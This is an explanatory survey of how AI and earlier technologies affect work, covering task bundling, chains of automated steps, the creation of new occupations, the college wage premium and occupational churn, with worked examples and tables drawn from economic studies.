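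In an invented job, a worker divides a six-hour day among three tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the day's output is the product of the three qualities. Two hours on each task gives an output of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If a free machine does one task at quality 1, half as well as the worker did, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. Even a mediocre machine is worth using in this job because it frees time for the other tasks.

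Giving the machine a second task at quality 1 would lower the result to 6 × 1 × 1 = 6. The machine's quality would have to be above 1.5 for a second handover to improve the result, and above 6 for replacing the worker entirely to improve it further. The threshold of 6 is three times the worker's quality at the start, because by then the worker would be spending the whole day on a single task.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's pay can rise when machines take over part of the job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable. Exposure scores, which average over tasks, therefore overstate job losses in this kind of work. The gain depends on extra time continuing to improve the remaining tasks, so it is small if, for example, a third hour on a task adds little.

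*Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, supports the idea that people do their remaining tasks better when others are automated. Cashiers normally scan goods and collect payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over payment. When a machine took over one of the tasks, they put more effort into the other. However, checkout work is much simpler than most jobs that AI now affects.

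People in the same job can fare differently even if its tasks stay bundled together. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, give each worker a separate skill level for each task. An accountant who is quick with spreadsheets but awkward with clients would lose if software took over the spreadsheets, while a colleague with the opposite strengths would gain.

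### Chains of tasks

Models of bundles usually treat each task separately, but much office work is a sequence. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who chooses a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps in a row, with the data scientist checking only the report. The paper calls such a run of steps a *chain*.

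Checking the report takes the same effort however many steps the AI has done, so giving it another step adds no checking but makes a mistake more likely. This can lead a firm to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes to build the analysis and 60 to draft the report, and checking either takes 20 minutes. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at drafting but only 30% at the analysis, and after each failure it tries again and the person checks again. Counting only the person's time, using AI for the analysis alone takes 67 minutes on average, longer than the 60 a person needs to do it. Yet having AI do both steps takes 74 minutes, compared with 82 if the person does the analysis and the AI drafts the report.

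| Who does what | Expected minutes of human time |
|---|---|
| Person builds the analysis and drafts the report | 120 |
| AI does both, and the person checks each one | 89 |
| Person builds the analysis, AI drafts the report and the person checks it | 82 |
| AI does both, and the person checks only the report | 74 |

On its own, the analysis would go to a person, because doing it takes 60 minutes and checking the AI's repeated attempts takes an expected 67. It goes to the AI instead because the AI does an adjacent step well.

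Small improvements in AI may change little for years and then suddenly make a long chain of steps worth automating. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of ten steps succeeds 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in data on how people use Anthropic's Claude and found that the steps AI carries out sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. AI did fewer of the steps it could do when they were scattered through a workflow. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so for part of the study a language model supplied it, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. The pattern fits the theory, although heavy users of AI might have other reasons to use it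 for neighbouring steps.

Over a longer period, firms can redesign the jobs themselves. A broad job is expensive because the worker needs every skill in it, while splitting it up adds the cost of handovers. AI can reduce both costs, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Demirer and colleagues say that a firm might replace several workers with one, possibly less skilled, who checks the AI's output. In the expertise model, whether that worker can be less skilled depends on whether checking is an expert task. If checking takes as much knowledge as doing the work, the checker still needs the full training.

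### What could break up radiology

Hinton made his prediction about radiologists at a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, comparing them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. He reasoned that AI would soon have much more experience of scans than any doctor. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), imaging software can now spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans, measure organs, sharpen blurry images and help draft reports. Even so, some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

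Measuring an organ is one of the easier parts of a radiologist's job, so software that does it leaves more time for difficult cases and conversations with surgeons. The expertise model would predict higher pay as a result, which fits radiologists' high salaries. But rising demand and public insurers' payment rules would have helped radiologists even if their tasks were easy to separate.

The bundle could be split up in several ways. For example, AI could find an abnormality, compare it with the patient's history, judge its urgency and draft the report, one step after another. If it did each step correctly 90% of the time, it would get all four right 66% of the time, and at 99% it would do so 96% of the time. A radiologist who only had to check the finished report could then handle many more patients. Employment would depend on whether the number of scans grew as fast as each radiologist's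 output.

Insurers or regulators could also let someone with less training check the reports. If a technician could do this safely, the radiologist's job would lose its most expert task and might change as the inventory clerk's did. AI could also weaken the bundle by explaining a scan to the surgeon well enough that the surgeon no longer needed to consult a radiologist.

A hospital bundles together people with different expertise, and an organisation run by AI might compete with it. *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), shows why human teams can beat an AI that is better than the average person. In its example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Weakness in either skill holds back the result, so each has an overall score of only 1.8 alone, but an equal mix of coders and writers scores 5. An AI that scores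 4 at both would beat either person alone but lose to the team.

That advantage depends on AI agents being bad at working together. In studies from 2025 that Imas and colleagues cite, groups of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, often because they lost information when handing work over or did not check the work properly. If AI agents learned to coordinate so well that output per agent kept rising as organisations grew, large AI-run firms could undercut human ones. People would then lose work suddenly as whole firms closed, even if no firm had ever found it worthwhile to break up a job.

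## Where new kinds of work come from

Each round of automation would leave people with fewer tasks if new ones did not keep appearing. Since 1940 the US Census Bureau has added airplane designers, sommeliers and wind turbine technicians to its index of occupations. Economists use the term *new work* for human tasks or job specialties that did not exist before, and call the resulting rise in demand for labour the *reinstatement effect*.

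Acemoglu and Restrepo include new work in the task model by letting the list grow at the end where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Tasks run from N − 1 to N, and machines do those up to the boundary I. A new task raises N, and the oldest task drops off the other end. If firms spend the same amount on every task, then

labour share = N − I.

In the earlier example, automating one more percentage point of tasks cut the labour share from 60% to 59%. If new tasks then raise N from 1 to 1.01, the labour share returns to 60%. Unlike automation, new tasks always increase the demand for labour in this model.

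### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

No statistical agency counts tasks as they appear and disappear, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes from American industry accounts. They started with the total wages employers paid and removed the effects of rising productivity, of growth in industries that use more or less labour, and of firms switching between labour and capital as prices changed. They attributed the remaining changes in each industry's labour share to changes in the division of tasks between labour and capital. They counted a fall over five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

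| Period | Displacement, effect on labour demand per year | Reinstatement, effect on labour demand per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

Displacement and reinstatement cancelled each other out from 1947 to 1987. Over the next thirty years, reinstatement made up for only half of displacement, which left labour demand about 10% lower by 2017 than if the two had stayed in balance. Productivity also grew more slowly, so the total wage bill grew slowly after 1987 and hardly at all after the late 1990s.

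If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the method measures only the difference, so its estimates of automation and new tasks are both probably too low. It also counts anything else that lowers the labour share, such as weaker unions, as automation. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their estimates matched separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

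### Eighty years of job titles

Census forms ask people to describe their job in their own words. Clerks match each answer to an index of roughly 30,000 job titles, and the US Census Bureau adds a title when enough people report work that does not fit. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 and discarded new titles that only reworded old ones. The index lags behind changes in work. Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their job as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and inventor of aeroplanes in 1910, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

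Most new titles are specialties within an existing occupation. The title "solar photovoltaic electrician", added in 2018, describes an electrician who has also learned to install solar panels. New work can therefore change the skills an occupation requires without changing the occupation's name.

Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that were not in the index in 1940. The figure is 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. But the public data do not record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assume that workers are spread evenly across an occupation's titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the researchers count 5% of its workers as doing new work.

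The same researchers later gained access to what people had written on their forms. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970. The older method puts that share at about one in three. The direct count may be too low, because a job counts as new only if its wording closely matches a new title, but the 60% figure is probably too high.

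New work also moved to different parts of the pay scale. Between 1940 and 1980 it appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. After 1980 far fewer new job titles appeared in factory and clerical work. For people with degrees, new professional work fully offset this decline, while for people without them, most of the offset came from low-paid personal and health services.

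### Which inventions create work

New titles appear mostly in growing occupations, but that does not show whether inventions caused the growth. Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents issued since 1920 with occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled a description of the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembled the occupation's job titles, which indicate what its workers produce. A patent could count as both. For example, a 1976 patent for a machine that processes mail counts as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for a way to strengthen fingernails counts as augmentation for beauty workers.

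Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new titles per decade. Automation patents did not predict new titles at all.

These patterns might arise because growing demand for an occupation attracts both inventors and workers. To address this, Autor and colleagues used only the variation in patenting that they could trace to breakthrough inventions two decades earlier. A breakthrough in the 1960s leads to related patents in the 1980s, largely regardless of the demand for a particular occupation by then. The table shows the effect on an occupation's employment, compared with other occupations in the same industry.

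| Period | Effect of 10% more augmentation patents, per decade | Effect of 10% more automation patents, per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | +0.52% | −0.28% |
| 1980–2018 | +0.28% | −0.51% |

Automation seems to have become more damaging to employment since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful and may have become less so. The estimates for 1940–1980 are too imprecise to establish this change on their own, and the one for automation cannot be distinguished from zero. A simpler comparison that ignores breakthroughs shows the same change more precisely, but Autor and colleagues still consider their measures too new for a firm conclusion. The best evidence for the change is that Acemoglu and Restrepo, using industry accounts instead of patents, found that a similar one occurred around the same time.

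New work comes from government spending and changes in demand as well as from inventions. Since 1980, the changing age of the population has increased demand for some services, and new job titles have appeared faster in the occupations that provide them, such as practical nursing. Competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it affected. In American counties where the government paid for large factories during the Second World War, the share of workers in new work was 0.35 percentage points higher than in other counties by 1950, although the shares had been no different in 1940. Many of the people who took up this work already lived there.

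### Who gets new work and what it pays

Among people in the same occupation, industry and county, those with an advanced degree are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do new work than those whose education ended with high school. Workers under 30 are also more likely to do it than older ones.

New work pays about 17% more than other work on average, mostly because more of it is in well-paid occupations. When Autor and colleagues compared similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium shrank to 1.8%. It was 3.9% for job titles that arose from a new technology, such as database administrator, and 1.0% for other new job titles, such as conference planner.

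The pay premium also depends on how recently the job title appeared. The next table compares pay in newer jobs in 2011–2023 with that of similar workers in jobs that already existed in 1970.

| When the title entered the index | Technology-linked titles | Other new titles |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | +9.6% | +3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | +4.0% | +0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | About 0 | −1.3% |

Autor and colleagues think the premium fades as more people learn the work. It could also fade because employers want less of that work, and their data cannot separate the two explanations. Either way, a new specialty that someone trains for at 25 probably won't still pay extra at 55.

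People who do new work may be more capable in ways not recorded in the data, and might have earned more in any job. Records that follow the same people from 1940 to 1950 partly address this. Those who did new work in 1940 earned about 1% more in 1950 than similar people, after allowing for whether they still did new work. About 19% of them were again in new work in 1950, compared with 7% of people who had been in older jobs, and some had moved to an even newer specialty. This suggests they learned something useful, though it could also mean that adaptable people seek out new work.

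### Is AI creating new work?

The most reliable measure of new work cannot yet show whether AI is creating any, because the latest index that Autor and colleagues used dates from 2018. Surveys give only a hint that it is. Among American firms that use AI, 11% reported a task that nobody had been doing before, but the software may be doing that task itself rather than creating new work for people.

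Some job advertisements have titles that hardly existed a few years ago. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) identifies seventeen kinds of role that AI agents might create, and reports that the job site Indeed listed about 1,500 American posts for an "AI Reviewer" and 1,460 for an "AI Workflow Designer". These are tiny numbers in a workforce of more than 160 million. A new title may also describe an old job, and advertisements record what employers say they want when hiring rather than the work people go on to do, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) acknowledges. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* also projects 50 to 80 new jobs for every 100 that AI displaces, assuming that the historical ratio will continue.

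New businesses are another possible source of new work. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite studies in which business formation rose by 10–20% in industries where AI can help with founding a company. These studies count applications and registrations, and many new businesses never hire anyone. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the company micro1, also examined payroll records up to early 2026 and found that industries more exposed to language models had neither created nor lost jobs at an unusual rate.

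One argument is that new work reaches payroll statistics late. An established firm can use AI to cut its support staff almost at once, while a start-up has to build a product and find customers before it hires. In the model behind this argument, if AI improved suddenly, paid hours would drop by 4.6% and then recover. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would dip by only about 0.25%, too little to notice in current data. But the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

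The history of computing gives their argument some support. By 1998, American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll jobs, while employment at older firms had fallen. However, in its first year a new firm can only add jobs, because it has none to cut. Many new firms also do familiar work, such as serving food, so the growth of new firms is weak evidence of new tasks.

Esposito and Zhang also point to the census index. Titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000, more than twenty years after the first mass-market personal computers. But the Census Bureau barely updated the index in 1990, so some of the titles from the 1990s probably belong to the 1980s. Autor and colleagues attribute the limited update to administrative priorities. In an earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin, the share of new work fell over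 the same period, from 8.2% to 4.4%. Computers may well have taken a long time to create new work, but job titles are poor evidence of how long.

### Why the past may not repeat

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better than machines at the newest tasks. That was reasonable when a programmer had to write out every step of a task, because nobody can do that before someone has worked out how to do the task. People did the new task first, and machines took it over later, if at all. If an AI system could learn a new task as fast as a person, it could do the task from the beginning. Creating new tasks would then raise output without raising demand for labour.

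AI that can learn new kinds of work would also undermine the pay premium for that work. New work pays more because few people know how to do it, and training more people takes years. Once one copy of an AI system has learned the task, a company can run as many copies as it has computing power for.

Economists have long worried that machines could leave people with little work. In 1983 Wassily Leontief compared workers to the horses that tractors replaced on farms. In 2020 Daniel Susskind described machines taking over more and more tasks until labour's share of income approached zero. Autor and colleagues accept that the task model allows this outcome, but reply that it does not fit the past, when the variety of human work grew and the labour share rose in some decades and fell in others.

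The past is a weaker guide than it seems, because the census index lists only the jobs that people did. New tasks that machines did from the start, such as automatic fraud detection, never became job titles, and Autor and colleagues say they cannot measure them. So nobody knows what proportion of new tasks went to people in the past, or whether that proportion was already falling before generative AI.

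People may keep some new work even if AI can learn quickly. Two-thirds of the people now doing new work have job titles with no close link to technology, such as drama therapist, and customers may prefer a human for some of those services. But these titles carry a smaller pay premium than technology-related ones. New tasks that require physical skill could stay with people for as long as robots lag behind software.

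If AI doubled the rate of displacement to 1.4% a year, reinstatement would have to run at four times its 1987–2017 rate to keep up. Even if new work arrived that fast, it might not give people lasting careers. If machines took five years to learn each new specialty, a worker who entered one at 25 would need another by 30.

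## Which skills past technologies made more or less valuable

Earlier technologies took decades to change which skills employers paid for, and they did not always favour the same workers. Power looms put skilled artisans out of work. Electricity and office machines spread through the United States while the pay gap between educated and less educated workers narrowed, because high schools expanded faster than demand for their graduates. During the computer age the gap widened again, and routine jobs in the middle of the pay scale declined.

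| Technology | Skills that lost value | Skills that gained value | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms, Britain | Weaving by hand | Running a power loom, learned in the mill | A few decades after the 1790s |
| Electricity, farm machinery and office machines, United States | Farm work with hand tools and horses | General schooling, which clerical jobs required | Farm employment fell for 90 years; high schools needed about 30 to reach most young people |
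| Computers, United States and West Germany | Calculation, record-keeping, repetitive factory work | Analysis, management, dealing with people | About 40 years from the 1970s |

### Hand weavers and power looms

Machines first raised hand weavers' earnings and later made them poor. In the 1780s British factories began to spin large amounts of cheap yarn, which people still had to weave by hand. Demand for weavers soared, and the 1790s became their "golden age". The economic historian Robert Allen (2018) argues in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* that these high earnings helped bring about the power loom, because they let mill owners profit from early looms that would have been too inefficient to use if weavers had stayed poorly paid.

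Someone choosing a trade in 1795 based on recent pay would have had good reason to choose weaving. Over the next few decades, weavers lost two-thirds of their earnings. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how a smaller number of power-loom workers, who were paid less and worked in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand artisans.

Power-loom weavers still needed skill. *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, by Bessen, uses records of individual weavers to show that they learned a great deal on the job. The loom took over some tasks and made skill at the remaining ones more valuable, so weavers became more skilled as mills automated more of the work. In *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008), Bessen estimates that much of the labour saved in nineteenth-century weaving came from weavers' learning rather than from inventions. But the people who gained the new skill were often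 not the people who had lost the old one. The new skill would not have appeared in school records, because weavers learned it at work.

### Electricity, offices and high schools

Electricity and farm machinery spread slowly. Thomas Edison invented a light bulb in 1879, yet only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1899 (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025, *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*). By the early 1920s, about half of factory capacity ran on electricity. Steam-powered factories had clustered their machines around heavy driveshafts, so owners had to rearrange the buildings before electricity could raise output much. Farmers began threshing grain with steam engines in the 1860s, but mechanised farming did not take hold until the petrol tractor arrived half a century later.

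Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) found in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* that the gap between clerical and production workers' pay widened from the 1820s to 1914. Large companies needed clerks, and few young people could attend high school. The economist Paul Douglas, writing in 1930, called the clerks of the 1890s "something of a non-competing group" because so few other people could do their jobs.

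High schools spread rapidly from about 1910, and by 1940 the typical young American was graduating from one. High-school graduates rose from 5.4% of the labour force in 1910 to 12.3% in 1930. Over those twenty years, white-collar pay fell by about 23% relative to the pay of less skilled workers.

Douglas thought office machines had helped lower white-collar pay by letting less skilled people do clerical work. Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, tested this explanation and found that pay fell almost as much in white-collar occupations whose technology had changed little. Douglas also blamed lower immigration, which had reduced the number of less educated workers. Immigrants' share of the workforce fell from 22% to 16%, but this accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the rise in the share of workers with a high-school education. The schooling of people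 born in the United States accounts for 5.9 points.

The growth in schooling would by itself have cut the premium by about 30%, more than it actually fell. Goldin and Katz conclude that demand for high-school graduates must have grown faster after 1910 than before. Office machines may have simplified some clerical work, but employers' overall demand for educated workers rose, and the supply from schools rose faster.

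### The race between education and technology

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen proposed in 1974 that pay gaps depend on a race between education and technology. New technology raises demand for educated workers, schools and universities raise the supply, and the gap widens when demand grows faster. Economists write this for college and high-school workers as

ln(w_S / w_U) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S / U)].

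Here w_S and w_U are the wages of college and high-school workers, and S and U are the amounts of work each group supplies. People who attended college without finishing count half towards each group. D measures how strongly employers' demand favours college workers. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how readily employers replace one group with the other. Goldin and Katz estimate it at 1.64, so a 10% rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers their pay premium by about 6%.

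In the 1980s the relative supply of college workers grew by 2.53% a year and the premium by 1.51% a year. (These are changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages when they are small.) The equation then gives the growth of demand:

2.53 + 1.64 × 1.51 = 5.01% a year.

Demand grew 2.48 points faster than supply, and 2.48/1.64 is 1.51. College graduates earned about 43% more per hour than high-school graduates in 1980 and about 66% more in 1990. If supply had kept growing at its 1970s rate of 4.99% a year, this premium would hardly have changed.

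Economists calculate D from pay and supply instead of observing it directly, so it includes the effects of everything else that changes relative pay. American unions weakened in the 1980s and inflation eroded the minimum wage, both of which hurt less educated workers. Goldin and Katz accept that these changes may account for some of the 5.01%.

Autor, Goldin and Katz later extended the calculation to 2017, with a value for σ of 1.62. The table gives changes per year.

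| Period | Relative demand for college workers | Relative supply of college workers | College pay premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 1.66% | 2.57% | −0.56% |
| 1939–1959 | 1.80% | 2.63% | −0.51% |
| 1959–1979 | 3.63% | 3.51% | +0.07% |
| 1979–1999 | 4.21% | 2.28% | +1.19% |
| 1999–2017 | 2.28% | 1.96% | +0.20% |

The college wage premium rose after 1979 mainly because Americans' years of schooling grew more slowly. Americans born in 1951 had 13.2 years of schooling on average, almost six more than those born in 1876, but those born in 1987 had only 1.1 more than those born in 1951. Autor, Goldin and Katz compare the four decades after 1979 with the four before, and attribute 62% of the change in the premium's growth to slower growth in the supply of college-educated workers and 38% to faster growth in demand for them.

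Demand for graduates has grown more slowly since the early 1990s, which is puzzling because computers were spreading quickly at the time. Part of the explanation may be that the model used to estimate demand treats all graduates alike. Between 1980 and 2017, the extra pay for each year of postgraduate study rose from about 7% to 18%, compared with a rise from about 8% to 14% for each year of college. Most of the recent growth in pay inequality has been among people with the same level of education, especially graduates, which the model cannot explain.

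A qualification can also stop being a sign of scarce skills. Goldin and Katz estimate that employers treated high-school graduates and dropouts as quite different workers before about 1950, with an elasticity of substitution of about 2, but have treated them as close substitutes since then, with an elasticity of about 5.

### Computers and routine work

Supply and demand for graduates cannot show which tasks computers changed. To find out, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used government job descriptions to rank groups of American workers by how much of each type of task their jobs involved in 1960. They then tracked the average worker's position in that ranking as employment moved between occupations. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) repeated the exercise with newspaper job advertisements in *The Evolution of Work in the United States*. The table shows how many percentiles the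 average worker moved.

| Type of task | Government job descriptions, 1960–1998 | Job advertisements, 1960–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analysis, such as research and design | +8.7 | +4.5 |
| Non-routine interaction, such as managing and selling | +12.2 | +9.9 |
| Routine mental work, such as bookkeeping | −5.6 | +7.5 |
| Routine manual work, such as operating equipment | −0.8 | −15.8 |
| Non-routine manual work, such as repairs | −8.7 | −13.4 |

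Job descriptions and job advertisements both show employment moving towards analysis and interaction. They give different results for routine mental work, probably because the two measures capture different things. The measure based on job descriptions scores how far a job requires people to work within fixed limits and standards, while the one based on advertisements counts words such as "calculate". The claim that computers moved people out of routine office occupations is therefore less secure than the claim that analytical and interactive work grew.

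Routine work was common in clerical and factory jobs near the middle of the pay scale. Secretaries, typists and similar staff fell from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024, and billing and financial clerks fell from 2% to 1.1%. Cleaning, caring for people and serving food involved few routine tasks, so computers had little effect on them. Between 2000 and 2010 employment grew at both ends of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern economists call *polarisation*.

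That pattern has since ended. Deming and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2022 the employment shares of low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, while the share of high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4. Low-paid service jobs had already stopped growing in the early 2010s, probably because their wages rose rather than because machines took them over.

Some evidence suggests that computers themselves changed the demand for skills. Autor, Goldin and Katz cite studies in which better broadband access and a British tax break for investment in information technology led firms to employ a larger share of graduates. Spitz-Oener found in *Technical change, job tasks, and rising educational demands* (2006) that skill requirements in West Germany rose most in the occupations that adopted computers fastest.

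### The same job with different tasks

Atalay and colleagues measured changes in what people in the same occupation do, using the text of 7.8 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. They counted words connected with each type of task in advertisements from 1950 to 2000, then split the change into two parts.

An invented example shows how to separate changes within occupations from shifts in employment between them. Suppose half of all workers are clerks, whose job advertisements contain 2 analytical words per 1,000, and half are engineers, whose advertisements contain 10. The average is 6. Later the clerks' figure rises to 4 and clerks fall to 40% of workers, so the average rises to 7.6. If employment shares had stayed the same, the average would have risen by only 1 point. The other 0.6 comes from the shift towards engineering.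 Change within occupations therefore accounts for 1/1.6, or about 63%, of the increase.

| Type of task | Words per 1,000 in 1950 | Words per 1,000 in 2000 | Share of the change within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analysis | 2.77 | 5.88 | 87% |
| Non-routine interaction | 5.06 | 7.39 | 74% |
| Non-routine manual work | 0.91 | 0.75 | 103% |
| Routine mental work | 1.89 | 0.85 | 102% |
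| Routine manual work | 0.97 | 0.06 | 85% |

A share above 100% means that the movement of workers between occupations slightly offset the change within them. Across all five types, 88% of the change happened within occupations. The share is also 88% if each job title counts as its own occupation.

Job advertisements for machinists almost never mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980, but mentioned them 0.8 times per 1,000 words in the 1980s and 1.7 times in the 1990s. From the 1980s to the 1990s, mentions of routine manual tasks fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000 words, while those of analytical tasks nearly doubled. Employers still advertised for machinists, but they wanted people who could do more than operate a machine.

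About nine-tenths of the fall in the use of words for routine mental work came before 1970, when only large organisations had computers, so earlier office machines or changes in how companies organised clerical work probably explain part of it.

Other researchers have found both larger and smaller shares than 88%:

| Source | Place and period | Change within occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Spitz-Oener, from surveys of workers | West Germany, 1979–1999 | Nearly all of it |
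| Atalay and colleagues, from job advertisements | United States, 1950–2000 | 88% |
| Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) | 2005–2015 | Most of it |
| *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, from government job descriptions | United States | One-third of the decline in routine tasks |

The lowest figure comes from the American government's occupational descriptions, which officials did not fully revise between editions. An occupation with an old description looks unchanged, so this source probably understates the share of change that happened within occupations. Job advertisements may overstate it. If employers in every occupation began to describe the same work in grander terms, the method would count this as change within occupations. The newspapers also carried few advertisements for construction and factory jobs. The German result is harder to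 dismiss because workers themselves reported what they did, and it supports the view that more than half of the change happened within occupations.

Changes in their tasks may also have protected some workers. In the study based on government descriptions, occupations that moved away from routine tasks avoided the falls in employment and pay that other equally routine occupations suffered. Freeman and colleagues add that how automated or repetitive an occupation was in 2005 did little to predict whether it grew or shrank over the next ten years.

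Changes in a job's tasks do not necessarily require workers to have more schooling. Spitz-Oener estimates that changes within occupations explain only about 36% of the rise in German workers' education.

### Occupational change since 1880

Deming and colleagues measured how fast American workers moved between kinds of work, using a figure they call *churn*. They divided jobs into about 20 groups and added up the change in each group's share of employment over a decade, ignoring whether it was a rise or a fall. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, adding 1.7 points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, adding 1.4 points.

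| Period | Churn compared with other periods | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | Higher than in any decade of the computer era | Farming's share of jobs fell by nearly 8 points |
| 1940–1970 | The highest since 1880 | Farming's share fell by more than 13 points, and transport's from 15% to 8% |
| 1990–2017 | The lowest since 1880 | Middle-paid jobs declined while professional jobs grew |
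| 2010–2022 | The highest since the 1970s | Office and administrative jobs lost 22% of their share between 2012 and 2022 |

The table may overstate the pace of churn in the first period, which covers twenty years because there are no usable census records for 1890. But churn does not count the disruption of moving from a farm to a town. A separate estimate in *False Alarmism* (2017), from ITIF, a think tank that wants faster technological change, also put churn at a historic low in the years to 2015.

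Churn was low between 1990 and 2017, but the skills employers asked for still changed. In the 1990s, one of the decades with the least churn since 1880, analytical words in job advertisements increased more than in any other decade that Atalay and colleagues studied, and all of the increase came from within occupations. Deming and colleagues' measure of churn cannot detect such a change because an accountant who starts using a spreadsheet is still counted as an accountant.

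Churn has risen in recent years, and Deming and colleagues suggest that AI may be one reason. Their main evidence is shop work, which fell from 7.5% to 5.7% of American jobs between 2013 and 2023. It lost 850,000 jobs while total employment grew by 19 million. Online retailers such as Amazon were already using AI to recommend products and manage stock, and output per hour in retail grew by 4–5% a year, about twice the average. Over the same decade, the number of stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to 2.8 million, and jobs for drivers of light delivery vans grew by 29%.

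People might well have moved their shopping online without AI, though, and the pandemic changed employment in many occupations at once. Churn was lower between 2010 and 2019 than in almost every earlier decade, so the rise came after 2019. Generative AI can only have contributed a little to the rise, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Deming and colleagues do not know whether the faster churn will last.

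### How far the comparison with AI goes

Deming and colleagues expect AI to spread over decades, as steam and electricity did. Companies still have to reorganise before AI has large effects, but they can give staff an AI system on computers they already have, whereas factory owners adopting electricity also had to replace driveshafts and buildings. Past delays therefore suggest that large effects will take more than a few years, but are weaker evidence that they will take fifty.

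The historical record is a poor guide to which skills AI will spare. Earlier computers spared work that was hard to reduce to rules, but AI systems learn from examples, so they can write, analyse and program, which are the non-routine tasks that gained value after 1960. In 2024, when AI systems were much less capable, Deming and colleagues predicted that judgement and decision-making would become more valuable as AI took over writing and coding, and that companies would expect more of professionals before replacing them.

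The race between education and technology could also lower graduates' relative pay, because the equation does not assume that demand for them will keep growing. If AI stopped D from rising while the relative supply of college workers kept growing at its 1999–2017 rate of 1.96% a year, the college premium would fall by 1.96/1.62, or about 1.2% a year. Graduates in full-time work earned about 96% more than high-school graduates in 2017, and after twenty years of this decline they would earn about 54% more. In practice, a shrinking premium would discourage some students from going to college, which would slow the fall.

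The expansion of high schools after 1910 worked because employers wanted general schooling and few people had it. Another expansion of education would help in the same way only if it taught skills that employers wanted and AI could not supply more cheaply.

If AI follows the pattern of 1950–2000, most of the change will happen within existing occupations, and employment figures by occupation will show little of it. Workers would then need to keep learning without changing careers. Hand weavers are the main counterexample, since many could not keep earning a living by learning new tasks within their trade.

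## How workers adjust through turnover, job loss and retraining

A workforce can change its skills in three ways. Young people can train differently from the people they replace, workers can move into jobs that need other skills, and workers can retrain. If young people do most of the adjusting, few existing workers lose out, but the change takes decades. Job changes and retraining work faster, but workers often lose pay in the process.

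### What retirement alone can do

Suppose everyone works for 40 years and the workforce has equal numbers at every age. Each year 2.5% of workers retire and the same number of young people start work. After T years, T/40 of the workforce is new.

New entrants help only if they have learned the new skills. If universities take five years to redesign a course and students take four to complete it, the first graduates with the new training start work nine years after the technology arrives. The last column of the table allows for that delay.

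| Years after the change | Workers who started since the change | Workers with the new training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 30 | 75% | 52.5% |

Retirement can also shrink an occupation without layoffs. If employers hire nobody, retirement reduces employment each year by 2.5% of its original level. The number of American accounting clerks fell by 32% in the 38 years to 2018. At that retirement rate, 95% of the clerks of 1980 would have retired by then, so employers could have made the whole cut by hiring fewer replacements. Over five years, retirement would cover only 12.5 points of the same cut, and more than a sixth of the clerks would have to leave before retiring.

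Actual turnover is faster than this, because many people leave an occupation long before they retire. But they still need work, and whether they can find it depends on how far their skills carry over to other occupations.

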